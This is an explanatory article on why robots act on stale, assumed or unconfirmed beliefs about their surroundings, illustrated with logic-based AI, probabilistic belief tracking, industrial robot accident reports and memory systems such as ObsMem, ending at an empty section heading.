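# Confident but unjustified beliefs in household and factory robots: how stale or missing information causes physical errors

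## What it means for a robot's belief to be unjustified

Robots in homes, warehouses and factories choose their movements from a description of their surroundings, such as where the furniture stands, what the gripper holds and whether the path ahead is clear. Cameras, laser scanners and touch sensors supply part of that description. Software fills in the rest from memory, the robot's own past commands or built-in assumptions. A robot can therefore act without hesitation on a description that no recent evidence supports. If that description is wrong, the robot can break things or hurt people.

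A household robot photographs a kitchen at 10:00, and its software stores the position of the top of a wheeled island that serves as the counter. At 10:20 someone moves the island half a metre. At 10:25 the robot returns with a glass, extends its arm to the stored position and opens its gripper, and the glass drops to the floor. When the robot lets go, its software treats it as true that a solid surface is just under the glass. Its evidence is one photograph, which was accurate when taken but is now 25 minutes old.

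Suppose a warehouse robot turns from a main corridor into a side aisle at full speed. A worker has left a ladder in the aisle, but a tall rack blocks the scanner's view until the turn, and the robot hits the ladder before it can brake. The robot's software had no evidence that the aisle was empty, because no sensor had observed that stretch of floor. It treated the aisle as empty because its path planner counted any floor without a recorded obstacle as clear.

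### Belief, evidence and justification

A robot's belief is whatever its software treats as true of the world when choosing an action, which doesn't imply an inner life. Some robots store their beliefs in readable form. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a manipulation system whose task record marks physical conditions as supported, contradicted or pending. In one task, the robot has to swap two T-shaped blocks. While it holds both in the air, the record lists its hold on them as supported and the exchange as pending. After the blue block slips, the next revision marks the hold on that block as contradicted and still lists the placement of the pink block as supported.

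A robot run by a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that turns camera images and an instruction directly into motions, may have no entry in memory for the counter. But if it opens the gripper at a certain point in space whether or not a surface is there, it still believes there is a surface, because the motion makes sense only if there is one. A builder can find such hidden beliefs by asking which changes in the world would make the action cause an accident, and whether the robot would respond to them.

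An observation is evidence for a belief if it was more likely to occur with the belief true than with the belief false. A fresh depth image of a flat surface under the glass is strong evidence that a surface is there, since bare floor would have produced a different image. The 10:00 photograph is strong evidence of where the island was at 10:00, but it is no evidence about whether someone moved the island at 10:20, because the photograph would be identical either way. It supports a belief about where the island is now only on the further assumption that counters seldom move. That assumption may be good for a worktop bolted to the wall and poor for an island on wheels.

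A belief is justified when the evidence behind it is recent, direct and reliable enough for the action that depends on it. The same photograph can justify driving towards the kitchen, where the robot can correct its course if the counter has moved, but not letting go of a glass, which is irreversible because the robot cannot undo its physical effect. Old records can also remain reliable for some uses. In the block-swapping task, the robot has to locate a fallen block again before picking it up, but the saved starting pose still gives the right place to put it down.

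A stored claim alone does not show whether a robot's belief is justified. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, a survey of systems that reason over images and text and act through a body, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the term "qualified belief" for a state estimate that comes with its confidence, provenance, freshness and the conditions under which it was acquired. Provenance records whether the robot saw something, heard it from someone, inferred it, predicted it from its own action or assumed it. They offer these fields as criteria for analysis and caution that not all existing systems report them.

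### True but unjustified

A robot's belief can be justified but false, or unjustified but true, as the examples of the glass and the counter show.

| | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| True | The robot looks at the counter as the arm descends, finds the surface under the glass and lets go. The glass stands. | The robot lets go at the position it stored at 10:00. Nobody has touched the island. The glass stands. |
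| False | The robot looks, finds the surface and lets go. In the same instant a child shoves the island. The glass falls. | The robot lets go at the position it stored at 10:00. Someone moved the island at 10:20. The glass falls. |

In the right-hand column, the robot runs the same program and makes the same motion in both rows, and only a third person's behaviour differs. The designer controls whether the robot looks before it lets go, but not whether the island moves.

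The upper-right cell, where the robot's belief is unjustified but happens to be true, is the dangerous one. A broken glass prompts someone to ask what went wrong, but an engineer who watches the robot set a glass neatly on an unmoved counter has no reason to look further. The warehouse robot could make its blind turn into an empty aisle for months without anyone noticing the problem.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with persistent memory, makes a closely related point. It notes that an agent with a body can reach its goal with a corrupted belief, and counts that as a failure even when the task score is positive. A false belief that did no harm is still easier to catch than a true but unjustified one, because comparing the robot's record with the room will expose the error. If the belief is true, the two will match, so an investigator has to trace where the belief came from,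 or change the room and watch what the robot does.

An error-free ordinary trial is weak evidence that a robot checks where the counter is before setting down a glass. Suppose each run has an independent 1 in 200 chance that someone has moved the counter, and a robot that never checks places the glass correctly whenever the counter hasn't moved. It has about a 78% chance (0.995^50) of completing a 50-run trial without an error. An otherwise flawless robot that always checks would pass almost every time, so an error-free trial is only about 1.3 times as likely with the robot that checks as with the one that doesn't. In a household where the robot that never checks sets down twenty glasses a day, the same rate means a broken glass roughly every ten days.

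Laboratory trials can hide a robot's reliance on an old observation. If staff put the furniture back before each run, and nobody moves it between the robot looking and letting go of the object, this reliance will cause no errors, however many runs the trial includes.

Published benchmarks have much the same gap. Of the 64 that Chen and colleagues examined, 3 explicitly assess whether the agent itself judges from feedback if its action succeeded or failed; checks by an outside evaluator did not count. The 64 comprise 23 benchmarks for software agents, 31 for robotic systems and 10 for the overlap between them, so the figure covers more than household robots. *Always-On Agents* cites a more specific warning from Ego2World, a benchmark built on cooking videos, that measuring the overlap between an agent's actions and the expected ones overestimates how often the resulting physical state is correct.

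### Where unjustified beliefs come from

A robot's belief can be unjustified for three reasons: the software used a default in place of information nobody gathered, the information is old and may be out of date, or the software recorded an action's effect without checking that it happened. Researchers in logic-based AI studied versions of all three problems long before robots worked in kitchens.

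The blind turn into the aisle rests on a default assumption, a belief that software fills in without observation. The logical rule behind it is the closed-world assumption, which treats anything a database does not record or imply as false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) illustrates the rule with an airline's list of flights. If the list has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a reader concludes that the flight does not connect them. The rule saves an enormous amount of storage because an airline flies only a small fraction of the possible routes. But it "presumes total knowledge about the domain", which Reiter thought was warranted in most applications.

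An airline can conclude that a flight missing from its list does not exist, because the airline decides which flights exist and lists them all. No one keeps such a list of the objects on a warehouse floor. If a robot applies the same rule to a map that contains only the obstacles its scanner has detected, it treats any place with no recorded obstacle as free. It then cannot distinguish floor that no sensor has observed from floor that a sensor has found to be free.

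The moved counter involves a different rule, which grew out of the frame problem. This is the problem of how a program can represent everything that stays the same after an action without listing each fact. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter gives the examples that painting an object does not change where objects are, and switching on a light does not change their colours. Ordinary logic needs a separate axiom for each of these non-effects, so a robot with 50 actions and 1,000 facts on record could need as many as 50,000 axioms. Reiter discusses a solution called the "STRIPS assumption", named after an early planning program. Under it, a program assumes that every action leaves every relation unaffected unless it can deduce otherwise.

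Between 10:00 and 10:25, the household robot drove, turned and grasped a glass. None of these actions moves the island, so the rule leaves the island's stored position unchanged. This is reasonable as far as the robot's own actions go, but the robot's model leaves out the person who rolled the island away. The result is a stale belief, one that was based on a good observation when it was formed but is no longer true.

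Reiter describes the two rules as "in some sense" duals. The frame rule lets a robot conclude that something is still true if it can't prove that it has changed, while the closed-world rule lets it conclude that something is false if it can't prove that it is true. Both rules create beliefs from missing information, and once stored, such a belief looks like any other unless the designer has recorded where it came from.

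Current systems that plan with language models apply no such explicit rule, and they still rely on old facts. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) analyzes 400 failed episodes of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, 100 from each of four task families. Memory-use errors, such as relying on an outdated location, dominated three of the families. In one of these, Dynamic Tracking, the difficulty was replacing outdated state with the latest evidence, and keeping more history would not have helped. Because the sample contains only one model's failures, it can't show how often robots in general make this mistake.

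The last source of unjustified belief is a robot's failure to check the effect of its own action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, gives the example of a robot that sends the command to close its gripper and records "cup held". The survey points out that the command may not succeed and that an unconfirmed entry can mislead later planning. The household robot makes the same mistake if it opens its gripper, records "glass on counter" without looking, and fetches a jug to fill the glass. If the entry is false, the robot still relies on it when it pours the water.

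Claßen and Delgrande, in *An Account of Intensional and Extensional Actions, and its Application to Belief*, show how a formal theory can give a robot an unjustified belief. Their example is a robot arm with an electromagnet that the robot cannot observe. A pickup works if the arm is down, the current is on and an iron object is nearby. The robot has established that the arm is down and the object is there, but has no information about the current. It executes a pickup and observes nothing. In the standard theory, it now believes that the current is on and that it has lifted the object, which Claßen and Delgrande call "clearly unwarranted". The robot forms these beliefs because, after each action, the theory discards every possible situation in which the action could not have worked, leaving only those in which the current was on.

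In Claßen and Delgrande's example, the current really is on, so the robot's conclusion is correct but unjustified, which puts it in the upper right-hand cell of the table. They fix the problem by letting an impossible action have no effect. The situations in which the current was off then stay on the list, as situations in which the object never left the table.

Errors of this kind accumulate. In *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions*, Delgrande and Levesque describe a robot facing three switches, all off. It tries to flip the centre switch but in bad light flips the left one, and still believes that the left switch is off. Without sensing, its beliefs become less accurate as it continues to act, because it updates them according to the actions it thinks it performed rather than those it actually performed. If it looks at the left switch just once, it can conclude both that the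 switch is on and that it flipped the wrong one.

### Belief as a probability distribution

The main alternative to the yes-or-no logical rules above is to track how uncertain the robot should be. This approach starts from partial observability, meaning that sensors reveal only part of the state of the world. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) formulated the control problem for a system whose states the controller cannot observe directly and must infer from outputs that depend on them probabilistically.

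Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought this work into AI and robotics as the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the robot's actions, the rewards, the possible observations and two sets of probabilities. T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a turns state s into state s′. O(s′, a, o) is the chance of observation o once the action has led to s′. The robot's belief state b assigns a probability to every possible state, and after each action and observation the robot computes a new one:

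b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, O weights that probability by how likely the sensor reading is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look the same. The robot starts with a probability of one third for each of the three squares that aren't the goal. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. After one attempt, it does not see the goal, and the probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second attempt, it still does not see the goal, and they become 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot is probably at the eastern end, but its belief still includes a 0.264 probability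 that it is elsewhere.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that a robot should keep the whole distribution, rather than just the most probable state, because it has to take its own degree of uncertainty into account to act well. A lost robot, for example, may do better to look for a landmark than to press on. Suppose the robot holding the glass believes with probability 0.9 that the counter is in place. If it stores only the most probable state, "in place", it lets go, whereas storing the 0.9 would let it weigh a one-in-ten chance of broken glass against the time another look would take.

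The method assumes a complete and correct model of how the world changes. If the designer sets the probability of the counter moving to zero, T carries its position forward with certainty, and a robot that was sure of the position at 10:00 is just as sure at 10:25. The robot's belief is then as stale as one based on the STRIPS assumption, even though the arithmetic is correct.

### Why high confidence is no safeguard

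Suppose the detector gave the counter a score of 0.98 at 10:00. The score measures how well that image matched what the detector has learned about counters. At 10:25 the stored score is still 0.98, whether the counter has stayed put or rolled out of the room. Chen and colleagues list confidence and freshness as separate fields, and a robot that stores only confidence has discarded the information it needs to tell these two cases apart. The old score may still be a fair guide in a home where the counter almost never moves, but the reason to trust it is then the counter's stability, which detector scores don't measure.

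Checking stored beliefs against one another does not help much either. *REMM* (2026), which presents a revisable memory for robot manipulation, warns that a controller can retain an "internally coherent but physically stale task state". In the kitchen, the stored counter position, the planned arm motion and the expected resting place of the glass all agree because the software derived the last two from the first. If a second recognition model also finds a counter in the 10:00 photograph, the first detector is less likely to have misread it, but the photograph cannot show that the island moved twenty minutes later.

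## Accidents and what the robot took to be true

The kitchen and warehouse aisle examples are invented, so it is easy to say what the robot believed in each. After a real accident, a reader has to work this out from a report whose writer focused mostly on injuries, equipment and safety rules. The answers to five questions usually reveal most of what the robot believed. They are given below for the glass that fell in the kitchen.

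1. Which action did the harm? The robot opened its gripper.
2. What had to be true for that action to be safe? There had to be a surface just under the glass.
3. What evidence did the machine have? It had a photograph of the island.
4. When did it gather that evidence? It took the photograph at 10:00, 25 minutes before it let go.
5. Which sensor or interlock could have contradicted the belief? A camera on the wrist could have, or a force sensor that registers whether the glass is resting on anything.

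An interlock is a device that blocks a motion unless some condition holds, such as a switch that cuts a robot's power when someone opens the gate to its cage.

A robot's action often depends on more than one thing being true. An arm that picks up boxes needs a box in front of it and nobody in the way. The designer has to include a sensor for the box because the arm can't do its job without one, but the arm will work for years without a sensor for people.

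Even when all five answers are available, the belief may not be the main cause. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from the CDC, the US public health agency, describes a die-cast operator who died five days after a robot pinned him. After the accident, his employer closed the gaps in the guarding with a fence, which the CDC said made unauthorized entry impossible. The fence would have kept him out whatever the robot's controller took to be true. So it also matters whether a correct belief would have prevented the injury, and whether a guard or a power cut would have prevented it regardless.

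### A foot in place of a box

At about 2:30 one morning in June 1999, a 23-year-old worker at a Nebraska meat-packing plant went to the upper level of a box-handling system to watch a colleague repair a conveyor. He stepped onto a second conveyor just below it, apparently to get a better view. A light beam crossed that conveyor near its end. Whenever something broke the beam, the control system treated it as a box ready for collection and sent a robotic platform to get it. The man's foot apparently broke the beam. The platform, which weighed about 140 kg, came down 3 to 4.5 metres and killed him.

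This account comes from the Nebraska Department of Labor's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* (1999), which draws on a site visit, interviews and police reports. It describes the machine's rule clearly enough to answer the five questions. The descending platform caused the harm, and the machine's evidence for lowering it was an interrupted sensor beam.

That evidence was only moments old, but a broken beam is only indirect evidence of a box. In normal production, boxes were presumably almost the only things that reached that spot, so a broken beam was a good sign that one had arrived. During a repair, with people standing on and around the conveyors, a foot could break the beam just as easily. The signal was then much weaker evidence of a box, even though the sensor was working as intended.

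If a real box had rolled into the beam while the man was leaning into the platform's path, the belief "a box is ready" would have been true, and the platform would still have hit him. A safe descent also required an empty path, and the department describes no sensor that checked whether the path was empty. The machine treated it as empty by default, much as the warehouse robot treats its unseen aisle. A scale or a camera that could distinguish a foot from a box would have prevented the actual descent, but not one triggered by a real box.

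The Nebraska Department of Labor attributed the death to a failure of lockout, the practice of cutting a machine's power and locking the switch so that nobody can restore it during the work. The repairman had switched off only the conveyor he was working on. The posted procedure also required him to lock out the carousel that stored the boxes, which would have cut power to the platform, but that switch was on the level below. The department concluded that following the procedure could have prevented the death. It also recommended a grate around the platform with an access gate that cuts the power when opened, and noted that the company had already acted on this. The lockout failure explains more of this accident than the false belief does, because the platform could not have moved without power, even if something broke the beam.

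*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes a similar error by a demolition robot. FACE is a US programme that investigates workplace deaths to prevent similar ones. The robot's operator wore the remote control at his waist and knocked it against the machine while moving a power cable. The machine moved and pinned him to a wall. It treated any movement of the controls as a command from its operator, just as the box-handling system treated any broken beam as a box. The bump would have been harmless if he had put the machine in emergency stop mode before touching the cable.

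### Space the sensors did not cover

A driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant in Washington State in December 2015. When its sensors detected an object or person in its path, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle. According to the manufacturer's manual, workers were supposed to trigger an emergency stop before removing the obstacle, after which someone had to reset the forklift by hand. If they skipped the emergency stop, the forklift resumed its task as soon as the obstacle was gone.

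Investigators believe the coordinator reached under the raised forks for a strip of plastic wrap without triggering the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling outside the area the sensors covered. When he pulled the plastic clear, the system reset and the forks came down on him. The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) gives this account but warns that it is based on preliminary data and is not a final determination.

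The vehicle could lower its forks safely only if nobody was under them. Its sensors detected nothing in their field, and this reading was up to date and, as far as anyone knows, correct. But the field did not cover the space where the man was, and the vehicle acted as if that space were empty.

The vehicle was designed to wait until a worker removed whatever was blocking it, so an obstacle's disappearance usually meant that someone had just reached in and taken it. The vehicle therefore restarted when a person was most likely to be within reach. Requiring a manual reset after every obstacle stop would have avoided this. The vehicle already had such a reset, but it applied only if a worker remembered to use the emergency stop, and employees told investigators that strips of plastic frequently set off the alarm.

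A colleague who looked into the warehouse found the man slumped over the vehicle, which then started moving again until the colleague hit the emergency stop. The Washington State FACE Program recommended training and spot checks, and cited a state rule that forbids employers to let anyone under the raised part of a forklift. Signs on the vehicle gave similar warnings. Following any of these rules would have saved him, but the restart rule was at least as much to blame, because it made his safety depend on an extra step each time a piece of plastic came loose.

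A machine can also lose track of a person it has already detected. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes an accident on 2 December 2024 in which an 18-year-old maintenance worker went into a robot's enclosure to clean a sensor. The entrance sensors stopped the robot, but a coworker who didn't know he was inside then closed the door and reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him.

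The robot could move safely only if the enclosure was empty. The closed door and the reset suggested that it was, but the door would have looked the same with someone behind it, and the person who did the reset was mistaken. An earlier signal from the entrance showed that someone had gone in, and nothing indicated that he had come out. This older evidence was better, but the restart overrode it. A controller that counted people in and out could have blocked the reset, as could a padlock on the power switch with the only key in the maintenance worker's pocket.

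### Accounts that conflict or stop short

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, seized and crushed a man sent by his employer to check whether it was working properly. The robot's job was to lift boxes of peppers onto pallets. Police believed that its sensor had identified the man as a box, according to the first reports, such as Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*.

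A day later, an unnamed police official rejected that explanation. He said security footage showed the man near the robot holding a box, which had probably triggered it, according to CBS News's *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). The head of investigations at the local police station described the robot as a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets. Police also said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a machine fault, according to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*.

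The two versions call for different fixes. If the sensor mistook the man for a box, the robot needed a sensor that could tell people from boxes. If he was holding a box, the belief "there is a box here" was true, and a better box detector would only have confirmed it. The robot also needed to check that nobody was holding the box. The footage supports the second version, which is more plausible, but both versions come from early police statements rather than findings. In either case, the man was within reach of a powered gripper. Cutting the power would have protected him, though that may not have been possible while he was testing the sensor.

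Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a trailer-hitch plant in Michigan, died in July 2015. According to the Fox News article *Lawsuit malfunctioning robot killed Michigan woman at work*, her husband alleged in a lawsuit that a robot from another section entered hers and tried to put a hitch assembly into a fixture that already held one, crushing her head between the two assemblies. If this is true, the case is an almost perfect example of an unjustified belief. The motion makes sense only if the fixture is empty, so the robot's software must have treated it as empty.

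The allegation against Prodomax, which built the assembly lines, never reached a verdict because the company settled confidentially with the victim's husband midway through the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man whose wife was killed by factory robot settles mid trial*. According to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, a judge dismissed a robot maker from the case in 2019 because none of its machines were involved, and released the parts maker Flex-N-Gate in 2021 because state law barred the negligence claims against it. None of these outcomes established whether the robot's alleged belief was based on a sensor on the fixture, a count of parts or simply an assumption that the previous part had gone.

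The death of Robert Williams at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, in January 1979 is often called the first killing by a robot. IBTimes UK's *A One-Ton Ford Robot Crushed a Man then Kept Working Over Him* (2026) repeats a popular version in which he went to check the stock by hand because the robot had produced conflicting inventory figures. A wrong count would explain only why Williams was among the racks. Whether the vehicle could move safely depended on whether its path was clear, which had nothing to do with the inventory.

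The courts gave fewer details of the event. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Williams entered the third level of the storage area to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind. A jury awarded $10 million against Litton, which had built the system, and Litton later settled. In the state supreme court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Levin (1989) held that Ford did not have to reimburse Litton. Levin calls the machine "malfunctioning", which is equally compatible with a false belief about the path and a mechanical fault.

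The same uncertainty surrounds the fire at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, in July 2021. The London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that around 800 staff had left the building before firefighters arrived, and there were no reports of injuries. Ten days later, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed the fire to a collision of three robots on the storage grid. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) reports that the fire brigade had earlier said the cause was not yet clear. Even if the company is right, the collision by itself is no evidence of a stale belief, because robots can collide either when the controller has an old position for one of them or when a brake fails while every recorded position is correct.

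### What the accident statistics can show

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the most detailed US count. Layne works at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency for research on workplace injuries. He searched the government's census of fatal occupational injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots over 26 years.

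He had to search the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", because the census had no separate code for robots. Its coded fields cover the victim's age, sex, race, industry and occupation, the object that caused the injury and the type of event. A typical event code is "caught in running equipment or machinery during maintenance, cleaning". None of the fields he describes records what the machine's software treated as true or how old its information was, so a death caused by a stale map can receive the same codes as one caused by a missing fence.

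Schoonover and colleagues describe the same gap more broadly, writing that data systems for worker injuries lack detailed information on how robot accidents happened. The totals also depend on the counting method. According to EHS Today, NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015. That is about 50% more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne thinks his count is probably too low because his keywords could miss cases. He reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the census, was considering separate codes for robots. Such codes would make the deaths easier to count but would not classify them by what the robot believed.

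Nobody can therefore calculate from these data what share of robot deaths involved stale or missing information, and the census gives no support for calling such accidents either rare or common. It also covers only deaths at work, so it would exclude a resident killed by a household robot, as well as errors that kill no one, such as breaking a glass or turning blindly into an empty aisle.

According to the written descriptions, 24 of the 41 deaths involved maintenance. Of the 17 maintenance deaths for which the type of work was recorded, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne treats such figures as lower bounds because many descriptions were short. During these jobs, a robot's usual signals may stop meaning what they normally mean, as the broken beam did in Nebraska. But people also skip the lockout during these jobs, and Layne's advice for traditional industrial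 robots is to keep people out of the cell and shut the power off completely. The data can't show whether misleading signals or skipped lockouts explain the pattern.

Telling them apart would require a record of what the robot believed just before it moved, with the source and time of the evidence. Investigators in Nebraska did not need one because the machine followed a single, simple rule. A robot that runs a learned policy has no such rule to look up, so unless it logs its camera images and sensor readings up to the moment of the accident, investigators may never find out what evidence it had.

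## Listing the beliefs an action depends on

Investigators trace an injury back to the belief behind it, but a designer can list the beliefs behind an action before the robot moves. The designer writes down every condition that must hold for the action to be safe and records four things about each: the value the software holds, where that value came from, when an observation last confirmed it, and which events could have changed the condition without the robot detecting the change.

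Keeping the action small helps. "Serve a drink" depends on dozens of conditions at different moments, whereas opening the gripper to release a glass requires a surface under the glass only when the fingers open. The conditions should be small too. *ERRAND* (2026), a method for maintaining the memory of software agents, splits stored knowledge into "atoms", facts that an agent can check one at a time. "The counter is ready" is too coarse for this kind of check, because a robot could confirm that the counter is in place and still miss a bag lying on it.

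The preconditions a task planner stores for each action provide part of the list, but they can leave out a lot. Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues, in *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, describe an office robot called Dora. Its ordinary model of moving between two places requires only that the places are connected and that the robot is at the first one. A more detailed model adds that the destination exists and that nothing blocks the route. Dora's planner uses the detailed model only to explain failures afterwards, because the extra conditions would slow down everyday planning. The detailed model is the better starting point for the list.

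Preconditions also tend to list what the task needs but omit bystanders' safety. The Nebraska platform, for example, waited for a box but did not wait for its path to be empty.

The list could go on indefinitely, since the action also depends on the floor holding and the power staying on. A designer can leave out a condition if it is unlikely to become false between its last confirmation and the action, or if the action does no harm when the condition is false.

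### The inventory for one glass

At 10:25 the household robot stands by the kitchen island, about to extend its arm and put the glass down. Its inventory of beliefs might look like this.

| Condition | Value held | Provenance | Last confirmed | What could have changed it unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter pose | Island by the window, at the stored position | Seen | 10:00 | Someone rolled the island away |
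| Surface height | 90 cm above the floor | Inferred from the front edge in the 10:00 photograph | 10:00 | Someone laid a tray or chopping board on it |
| Free area | A clear patch 30 cm wide at the near corner | Seen | 10:00 | Someone put down a bag or a pan |
| Glass in gripper | Held | Predicted from the command to close the gripper at 10:21 | Never | The fingers closed on air, or the glass slipped during the drive |
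| Clear arm path | Nothing in the way | Assumed, because the map shows no obstacle there | Never | Someone left a cupboard door open |
| No person in reach | Nobody | Seen on entering the kitchen | 10:24 | Someone walked up from behind |

All six values are definite, so a planner that used only the second column would go ahead, but the other columns show that some of the values have little support. Two have never been confirmed. Three come from a single photograph, so they cannot corroborate one another, and rolling the island away makes all three false at once. Because they share a source, the robot can also renew all three with one look from a camera on its wrist.

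Age alone is a poor guide to which row is weakest. The robot saw that the kitchen was empty only a minute ago, but a person can cross a room in a few seconds. Judging how weak a belief is requires both the time it was last confirmed and the list of events that could have happened since. Expressing that judgment as a number also requires an estimate of how often such events happen.

The rows also matter at different moments. Extending the arm depends on a clear path and on nobody being in reach, while opening the fingers depends on the island, its height and the free patch. It is therefore better for the robot to renew each belief just before the motion that relies on it than to check everything at the kitchen door.

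The inventory for the warehouse robot's turn is shorter. Its main entry is "aisle floor clear", with provenance "assumed" and last confirmation "never". The final column would have to include anything someone could leave on a floor, such as the ladder. Any reviewer should notice an entry that has no observation behind it and no limit on what could have made it false.

*ERRAND* points out that an agent confirms or refutes some facts during its ordinary work, without extra effort, while facts off its usual path get no such checks. A robot that crosses the kitchen twenty times a day will often see the island, so its entries about the island stay current. But it may not see a shelf in the cellar for months before being ordered to put a jar there.

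### What a record has to keep

A designer's table describes one moment, so a working robot needs software that fills in the same columns while it runs. *ECoMEM* (2026), a memory for robot control, encodes each record as a row of integers with separate fields for truth, status, confidence and age. Truth can be true, false or unknown, status can be tentative, confirmed or stale, and confidence is a whole number from 0 to 9. A record of the island can keep a confidence of 9 after its status changes to stale, and the control policy receives both values.

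A provenance field does not replace a freshness field. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) demonstrates this with software agents that inherit one-line memories, each linked to the record it came from. In one example, the source record dates from day 31 and the agent has to decide on day 79. In one version of the test, a newer record replaces the source on day 68, and in the other nothing changes. On day 79 the memory line is identical in both versions and its source link is correct in both, so the agent can find the newer record only by querying the archive.

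The household robot is worse off than the software agent because no archive attaches updates to its 10:00 photograph, so the robot has to look at the island again.

Dropping the source is worse still. *Always-On Agents* cites a result by Kwon (2026) in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but lost its source did worse than an empty memory. An agent with an empty memory has to look for the answer, while an agent that has a conclusion without its source already has an answer but no way to check it.

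Records may also need to include the conditions under which an observation could be repeated. *Epistemic Memory* (Ho, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that told objects apart by colour in normal light and later has only depth or heat readings. Its memory still distinguishes a red ball from a blue box, but its sensors may no longer be able to. The proposal is largely theoretical, but it suggests a useful extra column for the inventory, listing which of the robot's sensors could confirm each entry now.

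### How ObsMem labels a belief

*WorldLines* (Zhang, Su et al., 2026) presents ObsMem, a memory system for household robots that maintains most of these columns automatically. Every event comes with a list of those who observed it, and ObsMem stores the event only if the robot is on the list. When the robot hears someone speak, ObsMem stores the fact that they spoke as observed, and what they said as a separate entry marked as reported. For example, it records a laptop's location as observed if the robot put the laptop on the sofa, and as reported if a resident only mentioned that it was there.

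ObsMem then keeps several views of this material. One is a log of events that only grows. A second holds the latest value of each property, such as the laptop's location, and keeps all earlier values when a new sighting replaces the current one. A third gives each value one of four labels. To choose the label, the software applies the first rule below that fits.

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | At least one piece of evidence conflicts with the value. |
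| Uncertain | The number of events that may have changed the value since its last confirmation reaches a fixed threshold, or reaches a lower one and enough different people were involved. |
| Stale | At least one such event has occurred, or the robot did not observe the value itself. |
| Fresh | None of the above applies. |

Suppose the robot sees the island at 10:00, and the label is "fresh". At 10:05, as the robot leaves, it sees a resident walk up to the island, and the label changes to "stale". After several more people have gone in, the label changes to "uncertain". At 10:24 the robot looks through the door and detects bare floor at the stored position, and the label changes to "contradicted". ObsMem uses "stale" more broadly than usual, since the label also covers something a person told the robot a second ago.

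Keeping the old values matters as much as labelling the new ones. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) applies the same principle to a robot that searches for objects. When the robot fails to confirm a remembered object, the software stops using the memory to choose the robot's destination but keeps the original observation, so that a later sighting can restore the memory. According to the paper, one drawback is that this can steer the robot away from an object that is still there.

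### What the WorldLines tests found

In the WorldLines benchmark, language models write several days of family life in simulated households, including conversations, chores and changes to devices. A separate program checks that each action is physically possible before recording its effects. Each question has a cutoff time, and the memory system receives only the history visible before it. In one case, Bob's weekend coffee routine is set for 08:30, he mistakenly sets the timer to 04:00 one night, and the robot corrects it to 07:00. Asked about the mistake, ObsMem answered 04:00, while a rival system called Mem0 retrieved the routine and answered 08:30.

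Zhang and colleagues compared ObsMem with four other memory systems on 310 questions. All five used the same language model to write the answers and could give it at most five records. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 3, and the researchers rescaled the grades to between 0 and 1. ObsMem scored 0.713, and the next best system, A-mem, scored 0.575. The other systems often found the right part of the history but missed the event that mattered. A-mem retrieved a relevant session for 84% of questions, but only 36% of the events needed as evidence. ObsMem retrieved 54% of those events. On questions about timing, A-mem scored slightly higher than ObsMem, 0.692 to 0.667.

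On 21 planning tasks, ObsMem scored 0.684 and A-mem 0.542. The plans averaged 7.6 actions and about three remembered facts about the home, such as whether a container was open. The scores measure the quality of the plans, not how well a physical robot carried them out. The same team built the benchmark and ObsMem, and the competing systems are general-purpose text memories that were not designed for the physical state of a home. The results are good evidence that structured records beat loose text on this kind of task, but weaker evidence of how ObsMem would compare with another memory built for robots.

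To find out what the four labels contribute, Zhang and colleagues withheld them from the model that writes the answers, while the software kept updating them. On a subset of 62 questions, the overall score fell from 0.699 to 0.651. On questions about changes that stayed hidden until the robot observed them, the score fell from 0.278 to 0.000.

That last drop, from 0.278 to zero, is large but based on only six questions. Each question was worth up to 3 points, so 0.278 corresponds to 5 points out of 18, which means even the full system did badly. The score also fell to zero when the researchers left the labels in place but switched off the component that picks the most useful records. The safest reading is that labels can help with hidden changes, provided they reach whatever makes the decision.

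### Changes the robot has no way of knowing about

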